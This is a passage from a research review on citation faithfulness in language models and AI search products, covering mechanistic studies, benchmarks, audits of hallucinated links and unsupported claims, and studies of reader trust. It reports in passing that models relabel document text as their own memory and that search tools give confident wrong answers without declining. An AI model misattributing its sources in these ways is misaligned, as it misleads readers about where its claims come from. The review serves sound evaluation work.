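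Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the model cited the document because it had read the answer there, its activations at the answer token, "Kampala", would be decisive. They found effects concentrated at that token in later layers, but it wasn't among the most decisive positions. They conclude that the citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Matching "Uganda" also doesn't necessarily mean the citing is shallow, because a model has to find Uganda in the document before it can read the capital there. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. If the model still cited it for "Kampala", matching "Uganda" would be enough to trigger the citation.

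The researchers also strengthened or weakened the parts they had found, by multiplying their outputs:

- Multiplying by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct.
- Multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.
- Across the full set of questions, strengthening these parts produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. The best balance was at 1.1.

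These results confirm that the parts influence citing. They also mean that a developer could make a model cite more often without changing where its answers come from, so more frequent citations aren't necessarily more faithful.

The method carried over poorly to questions that need several documents. On 6,808 such questions from HotpotQA, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4% when the researchers multiplied by 1.2. At 1.3, the number of answers that were both right and correctly cited rose from 4 to 124, which is under 2% of the total. Some answers named a source in words, such as "from Document 1", which the scoring did not count. The mechanism therefore explains how one small model from 2024 cites when it receives one document and a question about one fact. That task is far simpler than writing the reports that current research assistants produce.

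### Right answers with missing evidence

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) shows more clearly how much harder citing is when an answer depends on several documents. Buchmann and Gurevych built CITECONTROL, a benchmark in which each question comes with about 20 documents. They know the right answer and which documents it requires, so they can separate response failures, where the answer is wrong and no citation could support it, from citation failures, where the answer is right but the model hasn't cited all the evidence. Most tests mix the two together.

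For example, suppose the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model gives this date but cites only the second document, that counts as a citation failure.

The table shows the average share of the required documents that models cited, counting only questions they answered correctly.

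| Model | One document states the answer | One document implies yes or no | Chain of two to four documents | Combining news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the model that van Dort and Heuss analyzed, cites almost perfectly when one document contains the answer, but fails to cite nearly half of the evidence when the answer depends on a chain of documents. Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the required documents across all chain questions and 76.1% across those it answered correctly.

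Models usually cited the document containing the words of the answer and missed the ones earlier in the chain. A model that cites only the report of the coup may have used the other document without citing it, or it may have known from training that Kinshasa is the capital, and CITECONTROL can't show which. On the chain questions, models cited better when the relevant information had probably been in their training data. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected the opposite, because models that already had the information would rely less on the documents.

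The researchers also built a remedy, CITENTION, which combines three kinds of evidence about each document:

1. The probability the model gave to its own citation of the document.
2. The attention that the model's heads paid to the document. One version weights all heads equally, another uses only the heads that proved best at finding relevant documents, and a third learns weights that predict how much the answer's probability would change without the document.
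3. Scores from two search programs that compare the document with the question and answer.

The system combines these into one score using a weighted sum fitted to examples with known evidence, then cites the highest-scoring documents. In tests on six models, the combination improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% on average, in relative terms. Attention alone helped most with longer answers about scientific papers and government reports, where the average relative gain was at least 10%.

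CITENTION makes citations more complete, but it doesn't show that the model used the cited documents. Even removing a document and measuring the effect is a weak test of whether the model used it. Abbas and colleagues removed passages one at a time and used the drop in the answer's probability to identify claims the model made from memory. This method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on their six models, where 0.5 is chance. If several passages contain the same number, or the model remembers it, removing one passage changes little. SelfCite trains models with a similar signal, rewarding citations according to the effect of removing text.

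### Citing memory as a source

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model could list "model memory" as a source when it hasn't used a document. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, built a system that does something similar. The model first reviews the documents and what it remembers about the question. It then writes a list of references, each either an exact extract from a document or a passage from memory with a confidence score, and then an answer that cites them.

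Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where governments signed the Treaty on European Union. One document says they signed it in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but no document gives the Dutch capital. The model can cite the first document for where the treaty was signed and its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for Amsterdam as the capital.

Shen and colleagues trained two Llama models on about 1,000 examples of this format. They set the confidence scores in the examples by having the model write several passages from memory and counting how many contained the right answer. This method uses the same signal as comparing repeated answers to spot invented references.

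The training raised the accuracy of both models, including on questions where the model knew the answer but no document contained it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 62% of these questions correctly after training, compared with 49% when the format was only explained in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 76% and 57%. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 0.1 on average. This result isn't directly comparable with the confidence scores in Alrajeh's legal test, which look much worse, because the two tests use different measures. A model that always states 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an average gap of zero, even though its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

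The labels could also be false. Shen and colleagues found that, on questions the model couldn't answer without the documents, it sometimes rewrote a document and presented the text as its own knowledge. This happened with 5.4% of references from the trained 8B model, compared with 14.3% when they only prompted it. For the 70B model, training made little difference (10.5% against 11.1%). This is the reverse of post-rationalisation, since the model labels text it has just read as coming from memory. The model generates "model memory" labels in the same way as other citations, so they need the same kind of testing.

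### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

Buchmann and Gurevych say that models should cite relevant documents even for facts learned in training, because citations exist to let readers verify the answer. Wallat and colleagues would leave such citations out. If the model in the Congo example had learned the capital in training, they would have it leave out the document about Kinshasa, an omission that Buchmann and Gurevych would count as a failure.

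The first view suits readers who only want to check a fact, because leaving out a sound source would make them search for it themselves. A model can also use the document it cites and still give a false answer, as it did when it took the claim about a 1967 iPhone from the cited passage.

A source is weaker evidence for a claim if the model searched for one that supported it. Suppose, for illustration, that each document has a 60% chance of supporting a true claim and a 10% chance of supporting a false one, independently of the others. A document picked in advance is then six times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. If the model instead looks through five documents for one that supports the claim, it will find one 99% of the time for a true claim and 41% of the time for a false one, a ratio of only 2.4. This is a problem for readers who open only the cited page, because they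 never see the pages that didn't support the claim.

In law, a citation is also part of the reasoning. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of how models reason about court cases and contracts, warns that generated citations are not sufficient evidence that this reasoning is faithful. Even when a cited case supports the model's conclusion, a lawyer may want to know whether the model considered the cases against that conclusion.

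Whether a model used the source it cites matters most directly when documents change. If a hospital lowers a dose in its guidelines, a model that relies on memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline. In the experiments with small changes to dates, this kind of error affected 4.6% of claims from Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% from Qwen2.5-14B. Nobody has shown that the error is as common with doses or in larger current models. But an organisation can test its own system without access to the model's internals, by changing a few figures in a copy of its documents and asking the same questions again.

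## Audits of search and research products

In the experiments above, researchers chose the documents and could change them. Commercial search products fetch pages from the live web, and their makers reveal little about how the products select them. Auditors therefore ask these products many questions and examine the results. Some count the pages that a system read but did not cite. Others follow the links it gave and check whether the pages exist, support what the system wrote, and are suitable sources for the subject.

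### Pages that systems read but don't cite

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied 13,929 answers from LMArena, a platform where users see two models' answers to their question and can pick the better one. The answers came from 11 search models by OpenAI (GPT-4o), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity (Sonar) in March and April 2025. Each answer had a log of the web pages the system had found. The attribution gap is the number of different pages in the log that the answer does not cite.

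| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

To compare the companies on similar questions, Strauss and colleagues split the expected gap into two parts:

expected gap = (chance of any gap) × (average gap when there is one).

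For a current-affairs question with five pages in the log, Gemini has an estimated 70.3% chance of leaving at least one page uncited. The expected number of uncited pages is 3.04, which implies an average of about 4.3 when there are any. For the same question, Sonar almost always leaves at least one page uncited, and the expected number is 3.12. Sonar usually reads ten pages, not five, so its typical number is higher. For GPT-4o, the expected number is only 0.18.

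Strauss and colleagues also estimated "citation efficiency", the number of extra citations a model gives for each extra page it reads. It ranged from 0.19 for a version of Sonar Pro to 0.45 for a Sonar model with reasoning, so reading ten more pages would add about two to five citations. Efficiency varied much more among models from the same company than between companies. They conclude that companies could choose to have their models cite more of what they read.

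However, this measure can give a good score to a model that cites nothing. It compares two models that answered the same question and relates the difference in citations to the difference in pages read. Suppose one model never cites, and its opponent cites four of every ten pages it reads. When the opponent reads more pages, both differences grow, so citations appear to rise with pages read. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the best scores, about 0.43, even though Google's models gave no citation in 92% of answers.

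### Publishers' interests

Publishers earn money from visits and licences. When a chatbot answers from an article without linking to it, the publisher loses a possible visit and has no record to support a demand for payment. Strauss and colleagues call this exploitation and warn that it weakens the incentive to produce good information. They note that the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 for using its content, and that Perplexity shares revenue with some publishers. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, is affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media.

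Links alone may not bring back many visits. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them. Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to adopt a standard log that gives every page an identifier and a relevance score. Publishers could then charge for the use of a page even if no reader opens it.

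Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, start from the user's interests. They argue that people who are allowed to read a page should normally be able to send an AI agent to read it for them, and that websites should restrict such agents only to prevent concrete harms. On this view, a system that reads ten pages for a user doesn't exploit anyone merely by reading them. But the principle covers only access, so a publisher could accept it and still want credit in the answer.

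### Problems with the attribution gap

A page in the log may not have contributed to the answer. Strauss and colleagues assume that it did, because they expect companies to have removed irrelevant pages from the log. But a system could find ten pages that repeat the same news agency report and write its answer from one of them. Citing all ten would credit pages that it didn't use and give readers more links to look through.

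The logs may also be incomplete. OpenAI's seem to list little besides the pages the answer cites, which would explain GPT-4o's tiny gap. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log, and in a limited test, OpenAI's search interface showed far more visited pages than the log did. A company that discloses everything its system reads will therefore look worse than one that discloses only what it cites.

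Another problem with the 92% figure for Gemini is that Strauss and colleagues counted only links within the text of the answers. The answers came through APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model. Google's API returns sources in a separate part of the response, which a product can display beside or below the answer. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) read that part and found about 11 links per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two Google models in the earlier sample, though their prompt asked for citations.

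In spring 2026, Seo and colleagues also collected Google's separate citations, using a prompt that let models cite as they liked. Only 8,069 of their 112,000 answers had no citation. Even if all of those came from the two Google models, at least 64% of Google's answers had a citation. These models were newer, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 92%. But that figure covers the text developers received in 2025, and people using Google's own products may well have seen more sources.

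Answering without a search is not always a fault either. Strauss and colleagues count it as another form of exploitation because the model relies on its training data. Their sample included requests for games and creative writing, where 40% of answers had no citation. A poem usually doesn't need one, and they didn't check which answers made claims that needed a source.

### Links that lead nowhere

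Rao and colleagues checked whether the web addresses that AI products cite exist. Their software requested each address and, if it got an error or no response, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the address had once worked. They counted an address with no archived copy as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed.

The audit covered ten systems that had answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Eight were models with search, and the other two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report with citations.

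| System | Addresses | Not working | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
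| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Google's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Together, the two deep research agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses and did far worse than Google's search models, while OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's search models. The agents' higher combined rate therefore reflects a problem with Google's agent rather than with deep research in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't check this from outside.

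In a second test, three models answered questions that experts had written in 32 fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 web addresses per question, and 4.2% of them didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, with 9.4% not working, and GPT-5.1 gave 46, with 8.5% not working. More citations didn't mean better ones, but the models differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude that asking one model for more citations would make them worse. In the first test, OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 addresses per question and still had one of the lowest hallucination rates.

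For Claude and GPT-5.1, the addresses in the second test came from the search tool's record of sources, which may include pages the answer never cited. A dead address in that record may be an outdated search result rather than one the model invented. Failure rates also varied by subject. For Claude, 17.4% of addresses in healthcare and medicine didn't work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

The archive has gaps, so some pages that existed may count as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count addresses that block automated visitors as failures. But when they opened a sample of these addresses in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so this choice hid very few dead links. Given the gaps in the archive, the true hallucination rates could be lower than the table shows.

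They also built urlhealth, a link checker that applies a similar test in 83 lines of code. Three models could use it while answering 435 questions and replace any address that failed.

| Model | Not working without the checker | Not working with it | Checker couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

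The rates below 1% leave out addresses that the checker couldn't classify, mostly because a site blocked it. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses from the earlier answers in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, about 1.2% to 3% of addresses still didn't work, depending on the model. That is a large improvement for such a simple tool, but the model has to act on the results. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were bad.

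### Working links and unsupported claims

A working link is useful only if the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports. Software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for eight of the models.

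| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

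A reader who clicks a link to see whether it looks right will therefore miss most of the failures. If we take the figures at face value, none of the 14 models reaches the decision rule's threshold of 0.84 for an ordinary claim. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 pass the threshold of 0.60, which applies if a bad citation does less harm.

But these figures may understate how often citations support the text. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it. If a link after four sentences is meant only for the last one, the other three can count as unsupported. The judge also failed any citation it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues mention 130 questions, but the share of reports each model completed successfully is always a multiple of 1/30, so each model probably answered only 30. Small differences between models may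 be due to chance.

The study also varied how much two of the models could search by limiting their tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search). The table shows the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every setting. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline in factual support to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages confuses which fact came from which page. Because they changed only the limit for each model, their result is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between products.

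Overload may not be the reason, though. A model that searches more may write a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. It may also write longer passages before each citation, which the software penalises. And a lower percentage doesn't necessarily make a report less useful. A report with 58 supported citations out of 100 contains far more checkable information than one with 4 out of 5, although its reader has to find the 42 unsupported ones.

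Seo and colleagues found the opposite relationship in ordinary search answers. Answers with one to five citations distorted the source in 33.7% of cases, compared with 28.2% for answers with 20 or more, but the share of unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%. The number of citations is therefore a poor guide to their quality, though readers tend to trust answers with more of them.

### Unsuitable sources

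Seo and colleagues also recorded what kinds of pages the models cited. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of citations, company websites 21.1%, official institutions 17.5%, and research 8.8%. In subjects where unsuitable sources could do the most harm, such as medicine and finance, models chose an unsuitable type of source 38.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

Readers may not be able to tell from an answer alone whether its sources are reliable or accurately cited. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported its content accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations distorted the source.

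Most answers have several citations, so many users see at least one bad citation. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers contained at least one citation that distorted its source, came from an unsuitable type of page or had a purpose at odds with the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distorted the source in 13.1% of its citations, but because it gave almost 13 per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distortion.

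Differences in how companies mark citations weaken the comparison of their distortion rates. Anthropic and Google mark which words of the answer belong to a source. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues took two sentences around each citation marker, which can include a claim that the citation was never meant to support. Part of the wide gap between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku may therefore come from the method. This problem doesn't affect the gap in unsuitable sources, which depends on the page cited rather than the sentence.

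### Where errors enter a research report

A deep research system often divides the work between several agents. Searchers find and summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. A claim or its citation can go wrong at any of these steps. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. They distinguished four errors:

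- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the support comes from notes that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the notes had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

One audit tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In the final reports from AI-Q, a system by Nvidia, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The figure was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open-weight model throughout.

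The systems made different kinds of errors. Most of AI-Q's errors began in its orchestrator. Of those, 70% concerned citations and 30% were hallucinations. MS-Agent's orchestrator almost always got the content right but the citations wrong, and some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

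Agents that summarised or quoted one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of single-page extracts had a problem, compared with 62.0% of summaries that combined several pages and 70.8% of sentences in the researchers' notes. The orchestrator had a problem in 30.9% of its sentences, but Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to it.

Their tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it reaches that made a mistake. If a researcher agent invents a figure and attaches a citation, and the orchestrator copies the figure without the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator, although restoring the citation wouldn't make the figure true. The automatic checks also matched human annotators' labels for only 76% of sentences.

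Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports. With only 50 questions, the gain in recall is just slightly larger than the uncertainty in each figure. However, the gain from the extracts fits the earlier finding that single-page extracts are the most reliable material in the system.

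### Tests with news

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, could identify news articles from extracts. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an extract from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

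The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other websites, which sends readers away from the original publisher. A licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee that a tool would cite that publisher's articles correctly.

Some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool that respects the block may be unable to find the article, and it should then say so. The test therefore partly measures whether tools decline to answer when they should. People also rarely ask a chatbot to identify an extract, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary questions about the news.

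The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on ordinary questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the assistants in 14 languages, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The German broadcaster DW (2025) reports that journalists judged 3,000 answers to questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" without knowing which assistant had written them.

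The EBU (2025) found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems. The report by the EBU and BBC gives a rate of 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant wrote a quarter of the answers, those three averaged about 17%. Gemini's poor result also suggests that the format of Google's API doesn't fully explain the missing citations that Strauss and colleagues found.

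The assistants may be improving. A BBC study from February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports 37% for the later study. Since the later study's overall figure was 45%, the 37% probably covers only answers comparable with the BBC's earlier ones. The journalists who judged the answers worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat news content better. Because the assistants' names were hidden, the journalists couldn't favour one over another, but they could still have been strict towards all of them.

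The broadcasters hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but neither they nor the Tow Center seems to have published a full repeat in 2026. Smaller tests that year looked at propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the error. Overall, the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did.

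Other reports from 2026 are less favourable. In July, Euronews reported that chatbots were citing an outlet under EU sanctions (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). In September, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots repeat content from Russia's sanctioned state media (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). These findings can be true alongside the more favourable ones, because a chatbot may reject a well-known false claim and still use a state outlet as a source for something else. It may also cite such an outlet only to contradict it, so auditors need to check how the answer uses the source.

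Earlier data suggest that AI search systems rarely cite low-quality news sources. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from a larger release of the LMArena data. About 9% led to news sites, and few of those sites had low quality ratings. The most-cited news outlet was Reuters for OpenAI's models, the BBC for Perplexity's and Indiatimes for Google's. A small number of outlets received a large share of the news citations, so more citations would not necessarily help small publishers.

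### Why audits rarely identify causes

An unsuitable source may appear in an answer because the search engine found nothing better or because the model ignored better results. Seo and colleagues suspect the search engine. They calculate that the company behind a model explains 96% of the variation in how often the ten models chose unsuitable sources, and 88% of the variation in how often they distorted them. The 96% is far above the roughly 44% that sorting ten models into five pairs would explain on average if the numbers were random.

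But besides sharing a search engine, a company's models usually have similar training and instructions, which could also affect which results they cite. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of the search from those of the writing. Of Perplexity's two models, the one with reasoning distorted its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the other, while the share of unsuitable sources was nearly the same. Reasoning may thus help a model report a page accurately without helping it find a better one. But the reasoning model also gave only half as many citations, so it may have left out the doubtful ones.

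Hirsch and colleagues suspect that some agents hallucinate more because their models are weaker, but they haven't yet tested this by changing only the model. To find the cause, researchers would have to give different models the same search results, and then give one model results from different search engines. Outsiders can't do this with the closed search systems inside commercial products, but they can with open-source systems such as AI-Q, where they can replace the model behind one agent and leave the rest unchanged.

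## Studies of how readers respond to citations

Auditors find unsound citations by opening every cited page, but ordinary readers may only glance at the link. Ideally, citations would make people trust correct answers more and wrong answers less. Most researchers have measured only whether people trust or prefer answers with citations, without checking whether those answers were correct.

### Trust in answers with real and random citations

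For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers in at most three sentences. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. Software, rather than the model, chose the citations by searching Google for the text of the answer and attaching the top results. For some participants, it attached links from other people's questions instead. Each citation was a number that showed its web address when someone moved the mouse over it.

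People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The number of citations explained only about 0.7% of the variation in ratings (calculated from the published test result, F(2, 3037) = 10.23, as 2 × 10.23 / (2 × 10.23 + 3037)). That corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.4 points between answers with and without citations. The result is also less certain than its p-value of below 0.001 indicates, because the test treats the 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

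According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. But people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked. Trust in these answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random citations therefore didn't raise trust once people had checked them, and how much they raised it otherwise is less clear.

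People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Since participants chose when to check, they may have checked because they already had doubts.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording, but one group also saw reference links. The links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and faulty links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

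But the faulty links were hard to notice. In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one. They left the other two answers alone because Google's own references were already faulty. Readers had to click the right link to discover the problem. In the smaller experiment, every random link was unrelated, and readers could see this from its address. This difference may explain why bad links reduced trust in only one of the experiments.

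### Right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of 308 participants saw eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both. The links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information.

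| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as citations should. People shown wrong answers with sources still accepted more than two thirds of them, and were more confident in their final choice than people shown wrong answers without sources (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

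The best format depends on how often the system is right. In the experiment, people reached the right answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the figures would have been 69.2% and 74.2%. Both are well below the 90% they would have reached by accepting every answer, so with an accurate system, too little trust would lead to more wrong answers than too much. In practice, people would probably learn to trust a better system more.

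This is close to a best case for citations because the sources were good. Kim and colleagues expect that junk or broken links would not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### How often readers open the links

The same experiments recorded how often people checked sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a small pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, also recorded this and tested whether people check more when the model's answer expresses uncertainty.

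| Experiment | What counted as checking | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Clicking a link | 25.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, 16 people thinking aloud | Clicking a link | 63.8% |
| Sohn and colleagues, no warning | Clicking "View Source" | 30% |
| Sohn and colleagues, with "I'm not sure" | Clicking "View Source" | 70% |

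People varied widely around these averages. In the main experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. The 63.8% figure comes from sessions in which people told researchers what they were thinking as they worked, which probably made them more careful.

None of these rates comes from a product in ordinary use. One in four ChatGPT users say they click on links, but that figure doesn't measure how many links they open. Search companies could measure this, but Li and Aral think the companies are unlikely to publish such experiments.

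At rates like these, readers' checking relaxes the decision rule only slightly. Suppose an unsound citation does harm of 4 to a reader who doesn't open it and none to a reader who does. If 25.8% of readers open it, the average harm is 2.97, and the threshold for an ordinary claim falls from 0.84 to 0.80.

Opening a source doesn't always reveal a mistake, either. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link reached the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking may have helped, or more careful people may have been more likely to click.

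### Warnings that prompt readers to check

The pilot by Sohn and colleagues, presented at a workshop in November 2025, had only six participants. They answered quiz questions with the help of a chatbot, which began its answer with "I'm not sure" in half of the 240 trials. Half of the answers cited a source that supported them, and the other half cited a real but unrelated source. Participants checked far more often when the answer began with the warning. After checking, they adopted 57.8% of the answers with a supporting source and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one.

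The increase in checking is large enough to be worth investigating further, even with six participants. Other results are harder to interpret. The reported totals imply that when participants didn't open the source, they adopted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching ones. They shouldn't have been able to tell unrelated sources from matching ones without opening them, so either the figures contain an error or the questions differed in some other way.

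Sohn and colleagues also report that the warning reduced adoption more when the source was unrelated (from 60.0% to 50.0%) than when it matched (from 63.3% to 56.7%). With 60 trials in each condition, the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but the paper doesn't separate the results for right and wrong answers, so we don't know whether the extra checking led to better decisions.

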